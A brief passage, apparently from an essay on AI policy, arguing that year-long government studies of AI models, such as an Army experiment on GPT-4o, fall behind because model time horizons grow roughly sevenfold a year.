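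Even a durable method produces results only for the models it has been tried on, such as GPT-4o in the Army researchers' experiment. At the current rate, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. If a government takes a year to set up and run each study, its results will always describe models with time horizons several times shorter than those of the models in use.
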